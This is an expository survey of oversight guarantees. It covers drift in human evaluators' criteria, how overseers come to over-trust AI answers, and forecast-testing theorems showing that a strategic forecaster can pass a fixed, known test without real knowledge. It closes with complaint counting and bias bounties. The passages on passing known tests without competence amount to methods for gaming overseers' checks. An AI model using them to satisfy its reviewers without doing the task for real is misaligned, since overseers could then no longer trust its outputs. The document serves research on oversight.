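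A change in leniency, by contrast, need not affect the advantage. If a physician becomes equally more likely to say yes whichever outcome is on the file, f stays the same. But comparing answers from different dates could still mislead a hospital. If the physician judges the real files in January and the simulated ones in June, and their rate of yes answers rises from 40% to 44% over that time, a perfect program will appear to fail by 0.04. Mixing real and simulated files in every session avoids this.

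Influence does break a guarantee when it moves the person outside the class. In the earlier example with strings of bits, a reviewer who ignores the order of the bits has no advantage against a program that outputs the fraction of ones. If an explanation happens to lead the reviewer to start checking the last bit, their advantage rises to almost 1/2. The guarantee no longer covers this reviewer, even though the oversight has improved.

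One could keep the class fixed by modelling a changing person as a single unchanging test whose input includes everything they have seen. But for 200 files of 1,000 bits each, that input is 200,000 bits long, and a lookup table for it needs about 10⁶⁰²⁰⁶ gates, compared with 10³⁰¹ for a single file. The input would also have to include anything else that changed the person's mind, such as a training course or a conversation with a colleague.

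### Predictions that change outcomes

A guarantee can also fail while the person's test stays the same, if people act on the predictions and thereby change the outcomes. Let q₀(x) be a patient's chance of survival before anyone used the program, and q₁(x) the chance once physicians respond to it. The advantage after the program comes into use is

| E[f(x)(q₀(x) − p(x))] + E[f(x)(q₁(x) − q₀(x))] |

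A guarantee based on historical files limits only the part containing q₀ − p. Suppose 10% of patients each have a 40% chance of survival, and the program correctly predicts this. Physicians respond by treating these patients more intensively, and 60% survive. The test "the patient is in this group and the outcome is 1" now has an advantage of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which violates a guarantee with ε = 0.01.

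Retraining the program on the new outcomes may not help. Suppose physicians give the intensive treatment exactly when the prediction is below 50%. Any prediction below 50% then leads to 60% survival, and any other prediction leads to 40%, so no prediction is correct. For each patient, the program could predict 49% or 51% with equal probability. Average survival and the average prediction would both be 50%, so a test that doesn't see the predictions would have no advantage in telling real files from simulated ones. But a reviewer who sees them could accept files that show survival after a prediction of 49% or death after 51%. The reviewer would accept 60% of real files and 49% of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.11.

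The problem arises because the physicians' response jumps at 50%. If survival instead fell steadily from 60% for a prediction of 0% to 40% for a prediction of 100%, predicting 50% would be correct. Whenever survival depends continuously on the prediction, at least one prediction is correct.

There may also be several correct predictions, some much worse for patients than others. Suppose physicians withdraw treatment from patients with very low predictions. If one program predicts a 10% chance of survival, the patient goes untreated and has a 10% chance, but if another predicts 60%, the same patient is treated and has a 60% chance. Both predictions turn out to be correct, so no test that compares predictions with outcomes, however powerful, can detect a fault in either program. To find out which program causes deaths, a hospital could hide the predictions for randomly chosen patients and compare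 survival.

### Learning one's criteria by grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people evaluating language models often don't know their own standards in advance. They need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are. The paper calls this *criteria drift*.

In one study, nine practitioners used a tool that writes automatic checks for a model's outputs and compares the results with the person's own grades of good or bad. In most sessions, the model had to list up to three well-known entities mentioned in each of 100 tweets. Five of the practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two practitioners first required every entity to be a proper noun, but later required only most of them to be. An output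 with two proper nouns and one common noun would fail under the old rule and pass under the new one, so the verdict depends on h.

The study shows that criteria drift happens but not how many verdicts it changes, because nobody regraded a fixed set of outputs at the end. It also leaves open whether the drift would stop if people had more than 40 minutes. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it would, because the practitioners adapted their criteria to the behaviour of one model, and another model would behave differently. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators' judgements kept drifting and diverging over three rounds. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats criteria drift as an established problem and argues that it is harder to handle when people give scores, because their rules must account for every input.

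Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked whether people who change their criteria after seeing outputs are refining them or *overfitting* them, that is, fitting them too closely to those particular outputs. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs wrote criteria for tasks such as advising someone on weight loss. They first wrote criteria after reading only the task, then added to or revised them after reading three answers by different language models.

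Some of the later criteria addressed faults in the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other criteria described features that the answers happened to have. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about clarity, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. They may have been overfitting to the answers they had read, or they may always have cared about clarity without thinking to write it down.

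The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because everyone in a field read the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues also did not test whether the later criteria led to better judgements. One could give two groups different answers to read, then have both apply their revised criteria to a third set. If the groups' verdicts differed more than they had with the original criteria, this would suggest overfitting.

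### Rating the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for drift by having people judge the same idea twice. In each of two waves, typically about three weeks apart, 63 researchers at Duke University rated six research ideas by an AI system and one *control*, an idea taken from a published paper. The control was the same both times, but the participants didn't know that an idea would return. Between the waves, Zhang, Wang and Chen used the first ratings to improve how the system selected its ideas.

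On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the AI ideas 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but they also rated the control 0.44 points higher. Subtracting each participant's change on the control from their change on the AI ideas left an average of −0.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain from the improvement disappears once one accounts for drift in the participants' standards.

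The data are too imprecise to establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no average drift. The interval for the corrected change in the AI ideas runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. Given how much individual changes varied, a study would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.44.

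The study provides better evidence that individuals are inconsistent than that their standards drift. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. They found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to originality, clarity and other qualities. A developer who tunes a system to one set of ratings may therefore be fitting it partly to noise, even if nobody's standards have changed.

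### What a control item can and cannot reveal

Because a control stays the same, any change in its rating must come from the judge or the circumstances of judging. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this to monitor language-model judges, which score other systems' outputs. The judge regularly re-scores items from a fixed set that people have already labelled. A change in the judge can affect these scores as well as the system's, but a decline in the system doesn't affect them.

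Detecting a small change takes many re-scorings. In one test, Li replaced the judge with another version of the model, whose average scores differed by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 items and one re-scoring for every 20 new outputs, the method detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 items and one re-scoring for every 5 outputs, which allowed for 180 re-scorings after the change, it detected the change in all runs on one dataset and 83% on another. The rise of 0.44 points out of 10 in the Duke study is proportionally smaller, and each participant re-rated only one item.

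People are also harder to monitor because they may remember the control. A researcher might rate an idea higher because they understand it better on a second reading. To measure this, one could show the control in the second wave to people who had not seen it. If their ratings matched those from the first wave, familiarity would be a likely explanation for the rise in the original group's ratings.

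The control's rating may also change for reasons that don't apply to other items. In the Duke study, the control came from a published paper, and participants rated such ideas well above the AI ideas. Reading several weaker ideas may have raised their ratings of the control but not of the AI ideas. Subtracting the control's rise would then hide a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a contrast effect. Adding a control written by the AI system would help.

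A few controls can easily miss a change in a specific criterion. The practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns would have passed an output containing only proper nouns both before and after the change, so that control would not have revealed it. A hospital that wants to know whether its physicians have changed how they judge patients on blood thinners needs controls that include such patients. Even then, controls can show only that the physicians have changed, not whether they have got worse. Li notes that if the right standard changes, the old labels become a poor reference until someone updates them.

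### Judging after seeing the system's answer

These studies do not isolate the effect of the system's own outputs on the judge. Recchia and colleagues studied people deciding whether to believe a system's answer. They began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone.

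On questions of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong answer. People did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one finds a mistake in the model's reasoning. However, people may have talked longer about harder questions, and the pattern did not appear for questions about long stories.

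Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the smaller one, 192 people answered two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, saw the answer from GPT-4, gave a new estimate, spent about 20 minutes on online research and gave a final estimate. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right 75% of the time. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for what to look up, which did not help. They were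 right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others.

Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Some of this is reasonable. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who is 75% confident in an answer should become 80% confident if they find no contradiction, and 33% confident if they find one. But their average confidence in wrong answers should fall to 66%. More generally, if people start with the right level of confidence and weigh the evidence correctly, research can't make them more confident in wrong answers on average.

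The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so either they misjudged the evidence or they had trusted the model too little at first. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, because several participants wrote that they accepted the model's answer after finding nothing against it. But everyone saw the answer before doing the research, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have concluded without seeing it. The model was also wrong on only 12 questions. Recchia and colleagues say the lack of benefit from their simple methods reveals little about the prospects for overseeing AI systems more generally.

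Accuracy is a poor measure of whether these judges were checking anything. When the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts 90% of its right answers and 74% of its wrong ones is correct 74% of the time, with an advantage of 0.16 in telling right from wrong. A judge who accepts everything is correct 75% of the time but has no advantage. If the model improved to 95%, the first judge would be correct 87% of the time and the second 95%. A hospital that selected its overseers by accuracy would therefore choose the judge who accepts everything.

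AI systems can also persuade people through conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, even when the experts had chosen their topics, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. After coaching, experts could match an AI system limited to human speeds and message lengths.

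These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people became better or worse at finding mistakes. A true argument can persuade a judge and improve their verdict, as some debates did in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. But the results make it harder to assume that a judge's error rate stays below a fixed bound after every message from the system.

### Whether to freeze a standard

Changes in standards are not always mistakes, so if a hospital had its overseers write down their criteria at the start and keep to them, their grades could become consistent but stop reflecting their opinions. One practitioner in the study by Shankar and colleagues chose to do something similar, twice giving a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

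Freezing the criteria also prevents overseers from acting on what they learn. A physician who noticed that the program overrates patients on a new drug could not start checking for the drug if it was not in the original criteria.

To test whether a new standard is better than the old one, one can apply both to cases whose outcomes are not yet known, then see which was more accurate. This works for survival, but it would be slow and difficult for research ideas, and Zhang and colleagues measured only how good the ideas seemed. For the lists of entities, the developer decides what counts as a good output, so there may be no independent fact to check. Shankar and colleagues question whether the outputs of such tasks have true grades before anyone grades them.

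Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs, so that the outputs can't narrow their standards. One practitioner in the earlier study instead wanted a rule that everyone look at 20 examples first. A hospital could combine the two by having physicians write criteria in advance, revise them after reading some outputs, and keep both versions. It could then test the revised criteria on outputs the physicians had not seen before revising them.

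## Passing a known test without knowledge

If a hospital fixes and publishes its overseers' criteria, the overseers become close to a single fixed test, and the developer knows exactly what the program has to satisfy. Statisticians and economists have studied this situation since at least the 1980s, usually with weather forecasting as the example. In Pomatto (2021), a tester wants to distinguish a true expert, who knows the probabilities that govern the outcomes and reports them honestly, from a strategic forecaster, who knows nothing about them but wants to look competent. For a wide range of tests, the strategic forecaster can pass as reliably as the expert.

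### Calibration with ten running totals

A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that anyone who forecasts the true probabilities will eventually be calibrated, so it seems reasonable to demand calibration. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can also be calibrated, whatever the weather does.

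This forecaster has to choose at random. Otherwise, an opponent who controlled the weather and could predict each forecast would make it rain only when the forecast was below 50%. It would then rain on every day with a forecast of 30% and on no day with a forecast of 70%.

One method uses ten forecasts: 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each stands for a range of ten percentage points, so the record for 25% is acceptable if it rained on 20% to 30% of the days with that forecast. Each morning, the forecaster uses any value whose record is acceptable so far. If there is none, it must have rained too often on the 5% days, because that range starts at zero, and too rarely on the 95% days. So there must be two neighbouring values where it rained too often for the lower one and too rarely for the higher one. The forecaster picks one of these two at random.

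Suppose there have been 3 rainy days too many when the forecast was 25% and 1 too few when it was 35%, both measured from 30%, where the two forecasts' ranges meet. The forecaster picks 25% with probability 1/4 and 35% with probability 3/4. Rain would increase the first error if the forecast was 25% and reduce the second if it was 35%, and a dry day would do the reverse. Because 3 × 1/4 equals 1 × 3/4, the expected effects on the sum of squared errors cancel whether it rains or not, apart from a remainder of at most 1. On average, therefore, the sum is at most T after T days, and the ten errors add up to at most √(10T) days. That is 10% of all days after 1,000 days, and 1% after 100,000.

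The method requires no knowledge of the weather, but it assumes that the weather doesn't respond to the forecast. *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Drucker, 2011) proves a related result for a single forecast. A forecaster who can choose when to make the forecast and how far ahead to look can predict the share of ones in the next stretch of any binary sequence to within ε, with probability at least 1 − ε.

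### Sandroni's theorem

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem extends well beyond calibration. Suppose a test reads n days of forecasts and outcomes, returns pass or fail, and *passes the truth*, meaning that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process generates the outcomes. Fortnow and Vohra explain in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009) that a forecaster with no knowledge of future events can then pass too. The proof treats the test as a game.

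1. The forecaster chooses a *theory*, a rule that gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history. An opponent chooses a sequence of n outcomes. The forecaster wins if the theory passes on that sequence, and otherwise the opponent wins. Both may choose at random.
2. The game is finite. There are 2ⁿ sequences, and all that matters about a theory is the list of sequences on which it passes. There are at most 2^(2ⁿ) such lists.
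3. Suppose the opponent must first reveal the probability with which they will choose each sequence. Those probabilities are themselves a process. The forecaster can report that process as their theory and, because the test passes the truth, wins with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. By the *minimax theorem*, players who may randomise do as well in such a game by committing first as by replying to the other player. The forecaster therefore has a random way of choosing a theory that wins with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence, even if the opponent knows the method.

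The proof shows that a strategy exists but gives no practical way to find it. A 20-day test has 1,048,576 possible sequences and allows more than 10³¹⁵⁶⁵² lists.

Drawing the test at random doesn't stop an uninformed forecaster from passing if the forecaster knows the odds of each test being drawn. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) prove this in *A Nonmanipulable Test* for tests that use only the forecasts actually issued, even with unlimited data. They also note that no single strategy passes all such tests.

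A forecaster who knows the test can pass it without knowledge, but a tester who knows the forecaster's strategy can design a test to catch it. A construction adapted from Fortnow and Vohra shows how. Any strategy for forecasting a yes-or-no event on each of 20 days gives probabilities to 1,048,576 possible sequences of outcomes. Averaged over the forecaster's random choices, these probabilities add up to 1, so some sequence gets less than one in a million. The tester chooses that sequence and fails a forecaster only if it occurs and the forecaster gave it a probability below 1%. An expert who knows the true probabilities fails less than 1% of the time, because they give the sequence a probability below 1% only when its true probability is that low. But if the sequence does occur, a forecaster using the original strategy almost certainly fails.

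### Asking for more, or assuming more

The theorem requires a test that ends by a fixed date and passes the truth for every possible process. A tester might relax these requirements, or ask for the forecaster's whole theory in advance, including forecasts for histories that never happen. An *exchangeable* process is one in which the order of outcomes carries no information, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The table shows whether a strategic forecaster can pass every test that passes the truth:

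| What the tester sees | Possible processes | Test with a fixed end date | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts issued | All | Yes | Yes |
| The whole theory | All | Yes | No |
| Forecasts issued | Exchangeable only | Yes | No |

Demanding the whole theory is not enough if the test has to end by a fixed date, because none of the proof's four steps depends on the tester seeing only part of the theory.

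Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that, with unlimited data, some tests of whole theories defeat every strategic forecaster. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that, as a result, nobody can determine whether this test rejects the theory that the outcomes are fair coin tosses when they follow a simple repeating pattern.

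Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test without that assumption. They start from a list of infinite sequences, such as all those that eventually contain only zeros, so that every finite history begins some sequence on the list. Around each listed sequence, the tester marks the sequences that share an opening with it, choosing the opening long enough that the marked sequences have a tiny probability under the theory. The tester repeats this with ever smaller probabilities and rejects the theory if the outcomes fall in the marked region every time. If the theory is true, the probability of rejection is zero. However a strategic forecaster randomises, there are sequences on which they are certain to fail, because those sequences lie in the marked regions for practically all the theories they might announce.

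The test is not a practical solution. For any finite list of processes, a strategic forecaster can arrange to pass with probability close to 1 under each of them. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an uninformed forecaster is likely to fail, and they don't confidently recommend using the test.

Restricting the possible processes can help more, depending on the restriction. Suppose each outcome is a toss of the same coin, and the forecaster must name the chance of heads before 1,000 tosses. They pass if the share of heads is within 5 percentage points of that number. An expert who knows the coin's bias passes more than 99% of the time. But if someone picks the bias at random, any number the strategic forecaster names passes only about 10% of the time, so for every strategy there is some coin on which it passes no more often than that. Step 3 of the proof fails here because a random choice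 among coins is not itself a coin with a fixed bias, so the forecaster isn't allowed to report it.

If forecasters may revise their numbers as the tosses arrive, they can report such a mixture, and the theorem applies again. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that a strategic forecaster can then pass any test with a fixed end date, even one long enough to determine the coin's bias to any desired accuracy. With infinite data, the outcomes reveal the bias exactly and the forecasts reveal how likely the forecaster thought each bias was, so the tester can compare the two using a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's test.

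### Easy to check and hard to pass

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the forecaster's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra show how much this matters with a test based on factoring. The tester reads the outcomes as a number followed by a list of numbers. If the list is not the prime factorisation of the first number, the forecaster passes. If it is, the forecaster passes only if it gave the list a probability of at least ε after seeing the first number. For example, if the outcomes spell out 391, 23, 17, the forecaster must have given "23, 17" a probability of at least ε after seeing 391.

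The test is easy to carry out, because computers can quickly multiply numbers and check whether they are prime. The true probabilities also pass, because each number has only one factorisation, and if its true probability is below ε, it appears less than a fraction ε of the time.

Yet a forecaster that could pass this test on every sequence could be used to factor large numbers. Someone would give it the number as the start of a sequence and draw the remaining digits from its forecasts. These digits would give the correct factors with probability at least ε, apart from the forecaster's small chance of failing. With ε = 0.05, about 60 attempts give a 95% chance of success. Experts believe that factoring large numbers is infeasible, and much of cryptography relies on this. In a second test, the outcomes encode a conversation in which a powerful prover convinces a checker of some claim. Passing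 this test without knowledge requires the ability to solve every problem in PSPACE, the large class mentioned in the discussion of debate.

A simple process can produce outcomes that are hard to forecast. For example, it can pick two large primes, multiply them, and print the product before the primes. A forecaster who knows the process would still fail, because forecasting the primes requires factoring the product. The test therefore detects computing power as much as knowledge, and "passing the truth" applies only to experts who can compute the exact probabilities.

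Chung, Lui and Pass, in *Can theories be tested?*, use tools from cryptography to study whether there is a test that informed forecasters usually pass and uninformed ones rarely do. They prove an incompleteness theorem for the most basic computational version of this question, in which a polynomial-time algorithm produces the outcomes. Limiting everyone's computing power therefore doesn't automatically make good tests possible.

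Sandroni's theorem is more relevant to testing practical forecasting algorithms than Fortnow and Vohra suggested in a 2006 preprint, because many practical tests don't contain a hard problem. *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that for every calibration test, researchers have found a polynomial-time strategy that passes it. The method above needs only ten running totals.

Fortnow and Vohra also show that a tester with somewhat more computing power than the forecaster can always catch the forecaster eventually, by simulating the forecaster's strategies and finding a sequence the forecaster considers unlikely. This is little help to a person overseeing a system that computes far more than they do. The factoring test is more encouraging for that person, because the tester does much less work than the forecaster.

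### Offering the forecaster a contract

A tester could also try to deter ignorant forecasters by fining those who fail. Suppose a forecaster receives $100 for taking a test and pays $1,000 if they fail. An expert who fails 5% of the time makes $50 on average. But an ignorant forecaster with a strategy that also passes 95% of the time makes the same amount, so the contract attracts both.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, prove that if expertise consists only of what someone already believes, any contract that all experts would accept is also acceptable to a charlatan, whatever the charlatan believes. They then define an expert as someone who can find out more after accepting the contract.

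The example has two possible outcomes and two models, each of which gives a different outcome a probability of 3/4. The contract pays a person $450 to name the outcome they think less likely, and they pay a $1,000 penalty if it occurs. A charlatan who thinks the models equally likely expects to lose $50. An expert who starts with the same belief can first run a pilot study that points to the right model 3/4 of the time. This lowers the chance of the penalty from 1/2 to 3/8, so the expert expects to make $75, minus the cost of the study.

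A charlatan who is confident in one model would still accept the contract, expecting the penalty only a quarter of the time. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can also deter every charlatan, whatever that charlatan believes. Their result also assumes that the parties care only about average gains, and that the tester can set penalties large enough to make research worthwhile.

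### Forecast tests and distinguishers

Passing a forecast test counts in the forecaster's favour, whereas the distinguishers used in outcome indistinguishability only compare two sources. Dwork and colleagues also point out that honest forecasts must usually pass a forecast test, whatever process generates the outcomes, while real outcomes can fail a distinguisher often.

For example, suppose an auditor compares survival in two large groups of patients and answers no with a probability equal to the difference between their survival rates. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other survive, the auditor answers no on the real outcomes 30% of the time. If a program predicts 55% for everyone, the auditor almost never answers no on its simulated outcomes. The auditor answers yes more often on the simulated outcomes than on the real ones, and this difference distinguishes them with an advantage of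 about 0.3.

This auditor could not serve as a forecast test. If everyone in one group survived and nobody in the other did, it would always answer no, even when the forecasts were perfect. Sandroni's theorem guarantees a strategic forecaster only the pass rate of the process that does worst, which is zero here. Dwork and colleagues show that a test every process usually passes can check whether outcomes look like draws from the stated probabilities, but its results can't otherwise depend on those probabilities.

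The two kinds of test still overlap. When tests have access to the prediction for each case, outcome indistinguishability is closely equivalent to calibration within each of many groups, and a forecaster can achieve calibration without knowledge.

### Known standards in oversight

A medical program that gives each patient a fixed prediction is in a weaker position than Sandroni's forecaster, because it cannot revise its predictions as outcomes arrive. It is like the person who must name a coin's bias in advance. If the program has no information about patients on a new drug, it must still commit to a survival rate for them. The hospital can detect a wrong rate by checking enough new patients, even if the developer knew the hospital would check.

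A program that updates after every outcome could become calibrated by keeping running totals, without learning anything about medicine. But it would need prompt feedback, and five-year survival outcomes arrive too late for the totals to guide the next day's predictions.

How strongly a pass indicates expertise depends on who else could have passed. If experts and strategic forecasters both pass 95% of the time, the hospital can't use a pass to tell them apart. If strategic forecasters can't anticipate the test and pass only 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of expertise by 9.5. Passing an unpredictable test can therefore be stronger evidence than passing a fixed one, but only if experts still pass it. A reviewer whose standards change at random may just reject more good work.

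The general theorem assumes a forecaster who knows the exact test and has unlimited computing power, which no real system has, so it doesn't show that an AI system could satisfy every fixed human standard without knowing anything. A more realistic concern is that a system could meet simple standards, such as calibration, without knowledge. Some forecasters can even pass a changing sequence of tests. A hospital can publish its general criteria and still keep the advantage of moving second if it chooses which groups and comparisons to test after the developer has fixed the program.

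## Guarantees for classes that are approximate or change over time

A hospital that chooses its comparisons only after the developer has fixed the program can't give the developer a list of its tests beforehand. It couldn't write a complete list anyway, because its physicians contradict themselves, learn on the job and change their standards. Some guarantees still hold for overseers like these, but they cover less than a guarantee for a known class of tests would.

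### Switching between tests at random

A guarantee for a class also covers an overseer who picks one of its tests at random, as noted earlier. To see why, suppose a physician uses test i with probability wᵢ, and no test in the class has an advantage above ε. Let aᵢ = E[fᵢ(x)(y − p(x))], which is the test's advantage with its sign. If the physician chooses the test without regard to the case or its outcome, their own advantage is

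| w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … | ≤ (w₁ + w₂ + …)·ε = ε

A physician who varies their test may be much easier to satisfy than one who always uses the same test. If a program overstates everyone's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, the tests "the outcome is 1" and "the outcome is 0" each have an advantage of 0.05, with opposite signs. A physician who tosses a coin to choose between them has no advantage unless they keep a separate record for each test.

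The bound fails if the choice of test depends on the case. Suppose half of all patients smoke, 30% of smokers and 70% of non-smokers survive, and the program predicts a 50% chance of survival for everyone. If 1 means survival and 0 means death, the tests "the outcome is 1" and "the outcome is 0" each have an advantage of zero. But a physician who uses the first test for non-smokers and the second for smokers says yes to 70% of real files and 50% of simulated ones. Combining the two tests in this way creates a new test, which the class may not contain.

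### A person who is close to a member of the class

The bound for closeness, ε + d, has a similar proof. If some member's function g differs from the physician's f by d on average, splitting f into g and the difference f − g gives

| E[f(q − p)] | ≤ | E[g(q − p)] | + E[ |f − g|·|q − p| ] ≤ ε + d

because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. With ε = 0.01 and d = 0.03, the physician's advantage is at most 0.04. If no prediction were wrong by more than 0.3, the bound would fall to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.019, but the hospital has no direct way to know that.

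A distance of 0.03 can allow large errors for a small group of patients, because it doesn't measure where the differences are. Suppose the physician and the model of the physician agree exactly on 97% of patients, and the other 3% take a new drug. The program gives the patients on the drug a 90% chance of survival, but only 20% survive. The physician checks their outcomes and the model ignores them. These patients alone give the physician an advantage of 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021, more than twice ε. In a population of 10,000, the program predicts that 270 of the 300 patients on the drug will survive, but only 60 do.

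The opposite case is worse for patients. If the model checks the patients on the drug but the physician skips them, a hospital relying on the model would expect its physician to notice a fault that the physician will miss. In both cases, a study of the physician could accurately report 97% agreement.

If some cases become R times as common, d can grow by a factor of R, as can the judge's error rate in a debate. For example, if ten times as many patients start taking the drug, d rises from 0.03 to 0.30, and the physician's advantage on those patients rises from 0.021 to 0.21.

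The other term, ε, is less predictable because it limits an average in which positive and negative errors can cancel. Among the smokers and non-smokers above, the test "the outcome is 1" has an advantage of zero. If smokers become 80% of patients, its advantage rises to 0.12, although no group has become more than 1.6 times as common. To guard against such a change, the class would have to include versions of each test that give more weight to smokers.

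### Counting complaints instead of listing tests

One can also give up on describing the class and deal with faults as people find them. Call a function f of the case a valid *complaint* if its values lie between −1 and 1 and its correlation with the program's errors, a = E[f(x)(y − p(x))], is at least α in size. The developer responds with the correction described earlier, but adds the whole of a·f(x) to every prediction instead of half. The average squared error then falls by

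E[(y − p)²] − E[(y − p − a·f)²] = 2a·E[f(y − p)] − a²·E[f²] ≥ a²

because E[f(y − p)] is a, and f² is at most 1. Cutting the new predictions off at 0 and 1 can only bring them closer to the outcomes.

Each valid complaint thus lowers the squared error by at least α². A program that starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone has a squared error of exactly 1/4, whatever the outcomes are, and squared error can't be negative. There can therefore be at most

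1/(4α²)

valid complaints, or 100 for α = 0.05. For α = 0.1 the limit is 25, compared with 33 for half corrections.

As before, the limit doesn't depend on who or what finds the faults, as long as they don't use outside knowledge. It would be the same for a physician who changes their criteria every week, for software, or for a thousand strangers.

The limit rises quickly as faults get smaller. A developer who accepted complaints with a correlation of 0.006, as in the earlier example of a group that made up 2% of patients, could face almost 7,000 of them.

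The number of complaints will usually be lower, because part of the squared error can't be removed. Gopalan and Hu split the error into the distance from the true probabilities and the variance of the outcomes around those probabilities. If the variance is 0.20, a program that starts at 0.25 can receive at most 20 complaints with α = 0.05. But nobody can measure the two parts separately, so a program with a squared error of 0.20 might have no faults left or room for 80 more complaints.

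### Bias bounties

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose paying people to find groups on which a program does badly, much as software companies pay outsiders who report security bugs. A participant submits code g, which decides whether a case belongs to the group, and code h, which makes predictions for that group. Let μ be the group's share of all cases and Δ the amount by which h lowers the average error within the group, with errors measured from 0 to 1. The submission is a valid *certificate* if μΔ is at least ε.

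The developer then uses h for cases in the group and the old program for all others, which lowers the overall error by μΔ. The developer can make at most 1/ε such updates. This is the same argument as before, because a complaint with correlation α always gives a certificate with ε = α².

Requiring both g and h prevents two kinds of bad report. Without g, participants could handpick a list of the program's mistakes, since any imperfect program makes some. Without h, they could report groups for which nobody can do better, such as blurry photographs.

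The developer checks each certificate on held-out data, which the participants never see. Because the measurement is imprecise, the method accepts a certificate if its measured μΔ is at least 3ε/4. With high probability, every accepted certificate then has a true value of at least ε/2, which limits the number of updates to 2/ε, and every rejected one has a true value below ε. If an update for one group makes predictions worse for an earlier group that overlaps with it, the method returns the earlier group to whichever previous version of the program worked best for it.

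The process ends with a program that is close to the best possible, or that nobody can show to be worse than that. Whether people find the remaining faults is an empirical question, which two experiments with students have tested.

In the first, 83 students in 36 teams at the University of Pennsylvania looked for improvements to programs that made predictions from census records. Each team worked on its own copy, and the developers did not protect the held-out data against repeated use. One of the most successful teams made 15 updates, which lowered the error rate from 28.0% to 16.7%. The first two updates, for men and women, produced 97% of the improvement. The other 13 were for groups such as real estate agents and people who worked without pay in a family business, and none would have met a threshold of ε = 0.01.

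*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger competition in which the teams improved one shared program. Over about a month, 139 students in 45 teams predicted the incomes of people in the southern United States. They made 6,914 submissions, 3,137 of which came from a single team that had automated the process and held up the queue for everyone else. The shared program accepted only 20 updates, from 11 teams. Its final error was only 0.01% lower than that of the best team's own model.

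People's knowledge seemed to help. Excluding the team that jammed the queue, the competition accepted 25.8% of updates that students found by hand and 13.6% of automated ones. In the earlier trial, too, teams that combined their own judgement with automated searches did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone.

The best models in the competition had similar errors but made substantially different predictions for many people. With probabilities, such a disagreement is itself the basis for a complaint. Let f be +1 where program A gives a higher probability than program B, and −1 where it gives a lower one. The correlation of f with B's errors minus its correlation with A's errors is

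E[f(y − p_B)] − E[f(y − p_A)] = E[ |p_A − p_B| ]

so at least one of the two correlations must be half the average disagreement or more. If the programs differ by 0.2 on average, anyone with access to both can file a complaint with a correlation of at least 0.1 against one of them, without knowing any medicine.

Bounties outside the classroom have been small and have worked differently. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for programmes in November 2024 and found five, all time-limited contests run by American organisations. Total prizes, where known, ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter's contest in 2021 lasted a week, and four judges gave more points to harms that affected more users. Kucenko and colleagues cite the criticism that this scoring discouraged people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people.

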